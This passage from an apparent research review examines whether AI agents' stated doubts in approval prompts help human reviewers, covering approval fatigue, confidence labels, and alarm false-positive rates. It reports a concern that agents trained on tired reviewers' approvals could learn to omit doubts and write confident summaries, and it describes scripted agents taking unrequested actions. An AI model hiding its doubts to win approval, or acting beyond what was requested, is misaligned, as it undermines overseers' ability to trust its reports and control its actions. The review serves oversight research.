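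One way to save reviewers' time is to hide the detail behind a button. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants did some of their missions with a display that let them choose between low and high transparency. They chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although choosing it carried no penalty. About a sixth of the students in the first experiment and about a quarter in the second never chose it.

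When they did ask for more, it was usually because a mission looked difficult. On average, they rated the difficulty of missions where they chose high transparency at 5.5 out of 10, and the rest at 3.9. Risk made no significant difference. They chose high transparency on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones. Having the choice did not improve their decisions compared with either fixed display.

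This is a problem for a button labelled "show the agent's concerns". Approving the deletion of "exports" looks like an easy decision. The administrator sees a vague request, a large folder and a single command, and has no reason to think there is anything to read. A reviewer can tell from the screen that a decision is hard, but not that the agent found something unexpected.

People also vary in how much they gain from more information. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that more information helped participants use automation more accurately only if they were better at focusing on relevant information and ignoring the rest. Telling people to be careful does not seem to remove this difference. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was poorly calibrated received feedback to slow down and check the display, but they did not become more accurate.

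### Navigators, plant operators and pilots

Most of these participants were students who had learned the task that day. Fewer experiments tested professionals. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a ship away from collisions and groundings. Transparency affected their understanding of the situation and their performance, but not their workload. This suggests that the benefits are not limited to novices. But the navigators had to interpret what the system was doing, not decide whether to stop it.

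*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes experiments in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In two experiments, operators benefited when the displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing. A third experiment tested automation that carried out whole procedures and did not reproduce the benefit. If that difference holds up, showing an agent's reasons in approval prompts is less likely to help, because a coding or office agent is much closer to procedure automation than to a controller for a single valve.

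The least favourable result comes from a US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), in which 24 trained Army aviators handled four tasks at once while automation took over some of them. When displays showed the automation's state and reasons, the aviators had a higher workload, monitored the system less well and understood the situation less well than when displays left this information out. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing it selectively or on demand.

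The aviators were handing tasks back and forth under heavy load rather than considering one proposal at a time, so the result applies most directly to reviewers who answer prompts in the middle of other work, as many do. The students' reluctance to ask for detail is also a problem for the Army team's advice to offer it on demand. The other half of the recommendation, to offer detail "selectively", may be better. The software would show extra information only when there was something unusual to report, without waiting for the reviewer to ask.

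### From vehicle advice to approval prompts

These results suggest that reviewers will probably decide faster and refuse fewer sound actions if an approval prompt explains why the agent wants to act. The results give little reason to expect that reviewers will stop more harmful actions.

Showing reviewers an agent's suspicion might work better, because it spares them a step that participants seem to have skipped. In the vehicle task, an error appeared as a symbol missing from a graph, and people had to compare the graph with the map to notice it. A suspicion could be shown as a line such as "There is rain on the drone's path that may not be in these figures." The Recommender could never have produced that line, because it had failed to detect its own errors, whereas an agent with a suspicion has at least partly noticed the problem. The experiments with uncertainty displays are the closest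 to this case, and their results are mixed but more encouraging.

When an approval prompt puts one sentence of doubt after four sentences of justification, the doubt may help reviewers refuse, but the justification tends to make them agree. An experiment that added both at once could therefore find no change in refusals even if the doubt was useful.

Reviewers would probably do worse in practice than the students did in these experiments. The students had nothing else to do, trained for most of an hour and learned after every mission whether they had been right. The experimenters told them that the Recommender was highly reliable but imperfect, and it failed on about one mission in five, often enough to remind them that it could be wrong. A person who approves an agent's actions may see hundreds of sound proposals in a row and may never learn that one they approved did harm. The vehicle display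 also used simple graphics in a fixed layout, which people learned to read quickly, whereas an agent's explanation is new prose each time.

Rejecting advice was also easy for the students, because Plan B was always available and was right whenever Plan A was wrong. But a reviewer who refuses to let an agent delete "exports" still has a full disk and may have to find another way to clear it. This gives reviewers a reason to approve that the students did not have.

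The largest difference is the source of the display. The Recommender's graphs accurately recorded its calculations, including any mistakes, and participants could check them against the map, which was an independent source. The Recommender was not built to win approval, and no attacker could write to its display. An agent writes its own account of what it is about to do. If it has overlooked the recent write to "exports", its explanation will read just as smoothly, and the administrator has no map to reveal the omission.

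## What happens when a machine says it is unsure

The simplest doubt an agent could show on an approval prompt is a statement of confidence without reasons, such as "I am 60% sure that this folder is unused". Experiments on such confidence displays therefore test the first premise more closely than experiments on explanations do, although most of them used older kinds of automation, not language models.

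### Accurate labels that changed nothing overall

In 2024, Tatasciore and colleagues added confidence labels to the vehicle task. Their 131 students each did 200 missions, with 25 seconds per mission. Half the missions used the low-transparency display and half used the more detailed high-transparency one. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions, and students were told in training that it was "only reasonably reliable".

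For 67 of the students, every recommendation had a label, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The training explained that these meant 90% sure and 60% sure, and the experimenters assigned the labels so that this was true. In each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations were right, compared with 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones. The other 64 students saw no labels.

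| Missions | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c | Seconds per correct decision | Workload (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students without labels | 88% | 73% | 1.99 | −0.31 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| Students with labels, all missions | 89% | 72% | 1.98 | −0.33 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Labelled "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| Labelled "highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 | 10.3 | 4.2 |

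The first two rows are almost identical, so having labels made no overall difference. The students did use them, though. When the label was "somewhat confident", they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice, took almost two seconds longer and found the missions slightly harder. Their response bias (c) moved clearly towards refusing, while the small difference in sensitivity (d′) between the two labels was not significant. The doubt made them readier to refuse without making them any better at picking out what to refuse. (The d′ values in the last two rows are lower than those above probably because each row has fewer missions, and the usual correction for perfect scores then pulls d′ down further.)

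The detailed display raised d′ from 1.81 to 2.15. As in the group's other experiments, this was because students accepted more of the correct advice (91% instead of 86%) while rejecting about the same share of the wrong advice (73% and 72%).

On missions with a "somewhat confident" label, students rejected 75% of the Recommender's wrong advice when they had the detailed display's graphs and 74% when they did not. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected the labels and the display to work well together. The label could have alerted students to study the graphs, where they could find the Recommender's error. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes an unexplained doubt will make reviewers investigate, because the evidence was on the same screen.

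One reason that accurate labels helped so little is that they had little to add. If a student knew nothing about a mission except the label, the best choice would be to accept the advice in both cases, because advice that is 60% likely to be right is still more likely right than wrong. The label could help only in combination with the student's own reading of the map. Signal detection theory gives the best cutoff for combining the two. If both kinds of error are equally costly, and p is the chance that the advice is right, then:

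best c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

With a d′ of about 1.85, the best c is −0.22 for advice that is 60% likely to be right and −1.19 for advice that is 90% likely. The students' values were −0.23 and −0.53, so they were about as strict as the formula recommends with the doubtful label and stricter than it recommends with the confident one.

Perfect cutoffs would have helped them little anyway. By the same formulas, someone with this d′ would be right on about 86% of missions with the best single cutoff and no labels, and on just under 88% if they also used the labels perfectly. About half of that improvement would come from accepting more of the "highly confident" advice, including about 60% of the wrong recommendations with that label. That would be a bad trade for a reviewer who mainly wants to avoid disasters.

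### Pilots who gained from a confidence display

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a much better result. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with an automated aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. The pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

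The aid's accuracy differed much more between high and low confidence than it did in the vehicle task. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time, but low-confidence advice only 25%. Some pilots said they rejected all low-confidence advice. That was a good rule, although it meant rejecting correct advice whenever the aid was unsure but right.

The same rule, rejecting low-confidence advice, would have worked badly in the vehicle task. Suppose that high and low confidence come up equally often and that a person has no other information. With McGuirl and Sarter's aid, always following the advice is right 57% of the time, and rejecting all low-confidence advice raises this to 82%. With the Recommender, always following the advice is right 75% of the time, and rejecting everything labelled "somewhat confident" lowers this to 65%.

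An agent at an approval prompt should rarely be in the position of the pilots' aid, because it should not propose an action it thinks is more likely wrong than right. But, as with the earlier "80% sure" note, the right choice also depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a needless refusal. If a wrong approval is k times as bad, a reviewer with no other information should refuse a "60% sure" action when k is above 1.5 and a "90% sure" action when k is above 9. The two labels are useful when k is between 1.5 and 9, because they lead to different decisions. Below 1.5, as with a routine test run, the reviewer should approve both actions. Above 9, as with an action that puts a company's only backup at risk, the reviewer should refuse both or find out more.

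The pilots could also watch the aid's confidence change and correct a mistake while still in the air, but someone who approves the deletion of "exports" may have only one decision to make.

### Graded alarms

Alarm designers have studied a similar problem. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, but a likelihood alarm system has more levels, such as a yellow light for a possible fault and a red one for a probable fault. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested such systems on 44 master's students in a simulated chemical plant in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. Participants did subtraction problems to order chemicals while an automatic checker inspected containers of the finished product. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container and could not inspect it themselves. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty.

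All the systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. The ordinary alarm's alerts were right 43% of the time, and participants using it repaired 38 of the 68 containers. The three-level system split the same alerts into 16 red ones, which were right 88% of the time, and 52 yellow ones, which were right 29% of the time. Participants using this system repaired all 16 containers with red alerts and 12 of the 52 with yellow ones. They made fewer wrong decisions than participants using the ordinary alarm, and a four-level system reduced errors further.

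A repair in this task is like a refusal at an approval prompt. The graded alarms helped by reducing unnecessary repairs, but participants missed about as many faulty containers as before. By analogy, showing reviewers how doubtful an agent is might reduce needless refusals without helping reviewers stop more bad actions.

People may also ignore mild doubts. The four-level system's lowest alert was right 18% of the time, and participants acted on only 1 of 34 such alerts, although about 6 of the 34 containers were faulty. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may have treated this level as an all-clear. That was reasonable here because a missed fault was as bad as an unnecessary repair. But if an agent's actions were irreversible, a reviewer who learned to ignore every "82% sure" would be making a serious mistake.

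### Why some confidence displays help and others do not

Other experiments found no benefit from finer gradations. In Bartlett and McCarley (2017), *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, participants judged whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its verdict, and in some experiments it also gave the strength of its evidence. Participants did about equally well either way, and far worse than if they had combined the aid's judgement with their own optimally.

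Two years later, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), the same researchers tried showing the strength of the evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal phrase, and a phrase with a visual aid. Performance was similar with all five formats. Replacing "fairly sure" with "70%" is therefore unlikely to make an unhelpful confidence display helpful.

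The gap between confidence levels explains much of this pattern. The pilots' low-confidence advice was usually wrong, and the plant's yellow and red alerts meant very different things, so people could do well with a simple rule for each level. But the Recommender's "somewhat confident" advice was still right more often than not. People also have few good reasons to overrule an aid that is right 93% of the time and always chooses the more likely colour.

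Tatasciore and colleagues suggest a second explanation: people depend more on a confidence display when they have other work. The plant operators had chemicals to order, whereas the students in the vehicle task had nothing else to do and could study each mission. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, and having other work does not guarantee that a display will help. In four dissertation experiments, Colcombe gave people a cockpit traffic alarm while they did a tracking or memory task. They did worse at that task when the alarm gave more false alerts, and adding a third alert level did not offset this. Wiczorek and colleagues' participants did no better at ordering chemicals with graded alarms either.

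A display can also prompt people to check more carefully. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, feedback advising people to slow down and check did not make them more accurate. A statement of doubt without details gives much the same advice. The study's detailed display did improve accuracy, but adding the feedback did not help people get more out of it.

Some prompts of this kind may still help. Slides by Taylor summarize a 2020 experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which cues to reconsider their trust helped people calibrate it, whatever form the cue took. The slides recommend showing these cues only when someone's trust clearly needs correcting. But better calibrated trust does not always lead to more accurate decisions, and a reviewer who is told only to "take your time" does not learn where to look.

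### Hedged answers from language models

Language models usually express doubt in sentences, and the wording seems to affect how people respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a model's wrong answers when these began with "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. People who approve an agent's actions may therefore pay more attention to "I'm not sure about this folder" than to "there is some uncertainty about this folder".

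Stronger wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers 4% of the time when they opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". All the figures are multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 judgements, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. If reviewers responded to an agent's "I'm not sure" in the same way, they would refuse nearly every action that came with it, including the good ones.

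*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's wording can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Readers never saw these probabilities. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' hidden confidence did.

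Another 179 people read explanations that opened with wording that conveyed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers may therefore give less weight to a doubt stated at the start of a long explanation.

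This is the best evidence that a bare doubt can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as making them cautious. It seems to conflict with the vehicle experiment, but the students in that experiment could read the map. Most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions, so the model's wording was almost all they had to go on. A reviewer who cannot read shell commands is in a similar position and may learn a good deal from "I'm not sure", while an experienced administrator may learn much less because they can already tell many good commands from bad ones.

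Steyvers and colleagues also made the wording match the model's hidden confidence. An agent that writes its own doubts may do this less well, and Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are overconfident on average. Readers may also misunderstand an accurate doubt. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) measured the probabilities that 19 models attach to 11 expressions, and the models' figures tended to be higher than the usual human ones. If an agent writes that a folder is "unlikely" to be in use, the word may stand for a higher chance than the administrator assumes, a misunderstanding that a percentage would avoid.

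More detailed displays of uncertainty have not solved the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information. Others saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words with higher uncertainty. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering.

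None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also checked less outside the model's answer. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept overconfident scores because current methods often produce them, so better scores might have had better effects. They also suggest that the questions may have been too hard for any display to help.

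Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, argue that cues such as "I'm not sure..." motivate people to verify an answer. They studied verification in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, and found that it improved user experience. People who verified through the agent's own explanation reported less trust and reliance than those who checked the information sources, but found the process smoother. Relying less on an agent is better only when its answer is wrong, so these ratings do not show which kind of checking led to better decisions. The ratings do suggest that people find it convenient to let an agent explain its own doubt, which would be a weak check if the agent had misunderstood the situation.

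### When a bare doubt helps, and what a reason could add

A doubt stated without reasons can improve a reviewer's decisions if the agent's confidence is accurate and the reviewer has little other information. It is also useful if the difference between "sure" and "unsure" is large enough to change the right decision, given the stakes. Otherwise it mainly makes the reviewer stricter, which a plain warning might do just as well.

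Showing high confidence also has a drawback. The students in the vehicle task rejected only 64% of wrong advice when its label was "highly confident". Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when an AI system's prediction was confident. They concluded that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident, give people the uncertain ones, and show them the AI's prediction. However, showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work this way. An agent's confidence may therefore be more useful for deciding when to ask a person than for helping that person answer.

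A doubt should help a reviewer more when it comes with a reason the reviewer can check. This is an inference from what the reviewer can do next, because none of these experiments compared a bare doubt with the same doubt plus a checkable fact. In the earlier example, an agent attaches notes to 12 of 20 bad proposals and 49 of 980 good ones. About a fifth of the proposals with notes are bad, so an accurate bare doubt on each would be "80% sure". A reviewer who cannot judge the actions independently has to treat all 61 alike, and refusing them all stops the 12 bad actions but also 49 good ones.

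Now suppose that each note gives a fact, such as the recent write to "exports", and that checking it gives the right answer nine times out of ten. With 61 checks, the reviewer would stop about 11 of the bad actions and refuse only about 5 of the good ones. The agent has raised the same 61 doubts in both cases, but here the reviewer can use the facts to separate the good proposals from the bad ones, which should raise d′.

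The vehicle experiments offer some support for this, since information about the Recommender's reasoning raised d′ and confidence labels did not. But students who had both a doubtful label and the relevant graphs still did not catch more of the wrong advice, which is a reason for caution. However, those students had to find the error themselves, whereas an agent that reports a discovery can point to it.

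The medical experiment raises a different worry. Its step-by-step display included the model's arguments for and against its answer, and the people who saw it did less outside checking. Reading those arguments could make people feel that they had already checked. A note about the recent write could have the same effect if the agent added its own verdict, such as "probably just the indexing program". A note with the time of the write and a link to the folder's log would be more useful to the administrator.

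## Repeated prompts, false alarms and reviewers' attention

The second premise in the case for showing suspicions is that the administrator has enough attention to read and use a note like the one about the recent write to "exports". A long run of routine prompts, or of notes that turn out to be false alarms, could exhaust that attention.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published the largest test of reviewers' attention in August 2026, when it announced that an automatic checker would replace most of Claude Code's approval prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester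 approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve the command.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, which Anthropic describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster all along.

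The early figure is more worrying than the drop. Five out of six testers approved a dangerous command even when they had answered few prompts, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Shorter sessions would not fix the other possible causes. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving from their everyday work, and others may not have understood the command or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

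The drop also doesn't show that testers got worse at recognizing danger, because Anthropic doesn't report how often they approved harmless commands. Suppose they approved 97% of harmless commands and 83% of dangerous ones early on. Their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.93. If they later approved 99.5% of harmless commands with the same d′, they would approve 95% of dangerous ones. The whole change could therefore come from testers becoming slightly more willing to approve any command.

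In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve too, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They may read plans more closely because a plan describes in plain language what the agent is trying to do. A plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one can be a request for changes, so the gap doesn't reflect attention alone.

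Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts, or none. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In 80 of the 290 reports of misused files that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. They would never see a suspicion that appeared only on an approval prompt.

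Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to show that the old prompts worked badly. The testers also had no files of their own at risk. Most importantly for the second premise, none of the prompts included a doubt from the agent, so the experiment shows how rarely people notice danger unaided but not how they would have responded to a doubt. A line such as "this will erase the live database" might have stood out after 50 routine prompts, or the testers might have clicked through it like everything else.

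### Habit, hurry or earned trust

People's approval rates also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their 11,429 reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

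Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust does, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. This is weak evidence, since better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents were updated during the period. But a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did, which counts against the idea that newer versions simply wrote better code.

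Interviews suggest that people check less for a mixture of reasons. The people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI system. Some deliberately left low-priority work unchecked. But one person described being "more mindless" when in a hurry, and some accounts indicated that people could check less without noticing at the time. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust.

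People who approve more of an agent's actions do not always supervise it less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may be watching the work as a whole instead of each request. If so, they would be more likely to notice a suspicion in the agent's running commentary than in an approval prompt.

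### How many flags would be right

Even an attentive reviewer may stop reading an agent's notes of suspicion, or flags, if they are usually wrong. How often they are wrong depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful, and flags 80% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer sees 4 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so only 7% are right. If the agent flags just 0.5% of the harmless requests and still catches the same 4 harmful ones, the reviewer sees about 9 flags, and 45% are right.

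In general:

share of flags that are right = hb / [hb + f(1 − b)]

Here b is the share of all requests that are harmful, h is the share of harmful requests that the agent flags, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. The table applies the formula to an agent that flags 80% of harmful requests.

| Harmful requests per 1,000 | Flags that are right if the agent flags 5% of harmless requests | Flags that are right if it flags 0.5% |
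|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 99% |
| 20 | 25% | 77% |
| 5 | 7% | 45% |
| 1 | 2% | 14% |

When harmful requests are rare, the accuracy of an agent's flags depends far more on how rarely it flags harmless requests than on how many harmful ones it catches. If 5 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, an agent that flags all 5 and also 5% of the harmless requests is right in only 9% of its flags. An agent that catches 4 of the 5 can flag only about 4 of the 995 harmless requests if half of its flags are to be right.

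The top row shows why experiments can make flags look better than they would be in practice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested approval screens with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and it cautions that real use will differ. With an equal mix, people would learn that this agent's flags are nearly always right.

Flags that are right 7% of the time can still be worth checking. If each check takes two minutes and shows whether the action is harmful, the reviewer spends 108 minutes on 54 flags and stops 4 harmful actions, or 27 minutes for each. A company would spend 27 minutes to save its only backup. Checking all 1,000 requests would take 33 hours and stop only one more harmful action. But the reviewer would find about a dozen false flags for every correct one, and might stop checking them.

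### How people treat alarms that are often wrong

Researchers have studied this problem for decades using alarms in simulated cockpits and control rooms. In this research, a false alarm is a warning about something harmless, whereas in the formula for d′ it is the approval of a bad action.

The best-known finding comes from Wickens and Dixon, who in 2007 combined 35 results from 20 studies of people using automated aids that diagnose problems. According to Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how people respond to alarms, they found that people did better with an aid than without one only if the aid was right at least about 70% of the time. Below that, they would have done better on their own. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold at around 75% and noted that people may keep depending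 on an aid that falls below it.

This threshold is a poor guide to an agent's flags because it counts every judgement the aid makes, including decisions not to flag. The agent that flags 5% of harmless requests judges about 95% of the 1,000 requests correctly, mostly because it leaves about 945 harmless ones unflagged. It passes the threshold easily even though 93% of its flags are false. An agent that never flagged anything would be right even more often, on 99.5% of requests. When harm is rare, the share of flags that are right is a more useful measure.

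False alarms and missed problems also affect people differently. Alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which here means only carrying on when the alarm is silent. Schuler describes a simulated flight task in which an aid detected 10 system failures and either raised 5 false alarms or missed 5 other failures. People monitored the aircraft's systems less well when the aid raised false alarms, and did worse on the other flying tasks when it missed failures. A likely reason for the second result is that people who can't trust an alarm's silence have to keep watching the gauges themselves.

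In a later experiment, misses affected only reliance, but false alarms affected both compliance and reliance. People whose alarm was prone to false alarms did worse at a second task than people with no alarm. Evidence that false alarms are worse than misses is mixed, however. Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots did better with an alarm that gave four false alerts for every miss than with one that made both errors equally often. If the first result carries over to agents, false flags could make reviewers ignore flags and trust unflagged prompts less.

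The most relevant experiments compared people who could check an alarm with people who could not. Manzey and colleagues ran four of them in 2014 with a simulated chemical plant, using alarms that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. According to Schuler, when alarms were usually false, participants who could not check them ignored many of them, an effect known as "cry wolf". Participants who could look at the underlying information ignored far fewer, even when looking took more effort, but they went back to ignoring alarms when their other task became more demanding.

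Schuler's own meta-analysis fits this pattern. The more often alarms were right, the more people acted on them without checking, and they checked more when the automation performed worse. So flags can still be useful when few of them are correct, if the reviewer has the means and time to check them. This again favours discoveries over bare statements of confidence. The finding is less reassuring for a developer who is busy with other work while the agent runs and may not have time to check.

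### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Hospitals have used warnings of this kind on a large scale. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the prescribing software shows an alert, but the doctor can override it and prescribe them anyway. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of them on average, and between 55% and 96% in individual studies.

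Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or sound clinical judgment. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The alerts were at fault at the low end, where clinicians were almost always right to dismiss them, but at the high end clinicians were dismissing warnings they needed.

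False alerts may themselves make overriding a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become so automatic that clinicians also miss the true alerts. This is hard to prove, because researchers have mostly inferred fatigue from overrides and response times, as *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* notes. High override rates alone don't show whether clinicians are tired or have read the alerts and disagree with them. Only five of O'Sullivan and colleagues' 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

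Some evidence links more alerts to reduced attention. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But the study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on self-reports. Nurses on busier wards may receive more alerts and have less time to read them.

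### Do agents wear down their overseers?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the damage goes beyond tiredness at the end of a session. Someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging the safety of each step, and the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. The agent also does the work that used to keep the person's skills and knowledge of the task up to date. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it does more of the work.

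Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. Tired reviewers tend to approve fluent, confident summaries, so training on their approvals would reward agents for writing such summaries. By the same logic, an agent could learn to leave out its doubts if mentioning them made approval less likely.

Their position paper reports no new experiment. It draws on older research on automation, studies of people who write or reason with AI systems, and developers' accounts of supervising agents. This evidence makes a loss of skill plausible, but little of it measures how well people answer approval prompts after months of practice. Yu and colleagues' data comes closest, but better code could explain much of what they found.

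Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent expects a person to authorize actions in the middle of a plan. This difference is a good reason to think that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because reading an explanation takes the same attention and judgement that fatigue has already reduced. Reading a note of suspicion takes attention and judgement too, although a single fact with a link to a log takes less of both than a page of reasoning does.

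### Would fewer prompts restore attention?

Designers can ask people for approval less often and save the prompts for actions that need judgement, but the evidence that people then pay more attention to the remaining prompts is weak. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting agents take some actions without approval, grouping related actions into one review, and giving reviewers breaks and rotation between tasks. Wang and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that running commands in a sealed-off environment cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

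Some of the evidence comes from simulations that assume fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who makes no mistakes for a set number of prompts and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further prompt, down to a floor of 20%. When that number was 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through if the reviewer saw all 125 actions in the test, and 42% got through if the reviewer saw only the 64% of actions that a risk-scoring program rated most dangerous. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers. Kodathala and colleagues ran a similar simulation and found that the best policy changed with the assumptions about fatigue. They also point out that cutting prompts helps only if the important ones remain.

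*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest experiment with real people. The participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or deny each of the 18 actions, and it approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and prompted for the other 10, including all seven unrequested ones. This group approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

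Unrequested actions made up 39% of the first group's prompts and 70% of the second group's. The second group's prompts were fewer and better chosen, but they did not make people noticeably more careful. A third group wrote rules in advance for when the agent should ask. They saw about 11 prompts each and approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. That figure is harder to interpret, because these participants saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

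Yan's experiment is not a fair test of fatigue, because the session took about 11 minutes and nothing real was at stake. People who had answered only 18 prompts may not have lost much attention that could be restored. A fair test would need sessions long enough for the group with more prompts to tire. Hospital research has not settled the matter either, because ranking alerts by severity and suppressing those that clinicians usually dismiss have worked only in single-site studies.

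Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Planted errors could also make flags more credible. If a company added 10 harmful requests with flags to the earlier 1,000, the reviewer would see about 64 flags, and 14 of them (22%, up from 7%) would be correct. However, reviewers would spend time refusing fakes, and those who learned to recognize the fakes might go on ignoring the real flags.

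## How warnings and explanations can increase overreliance

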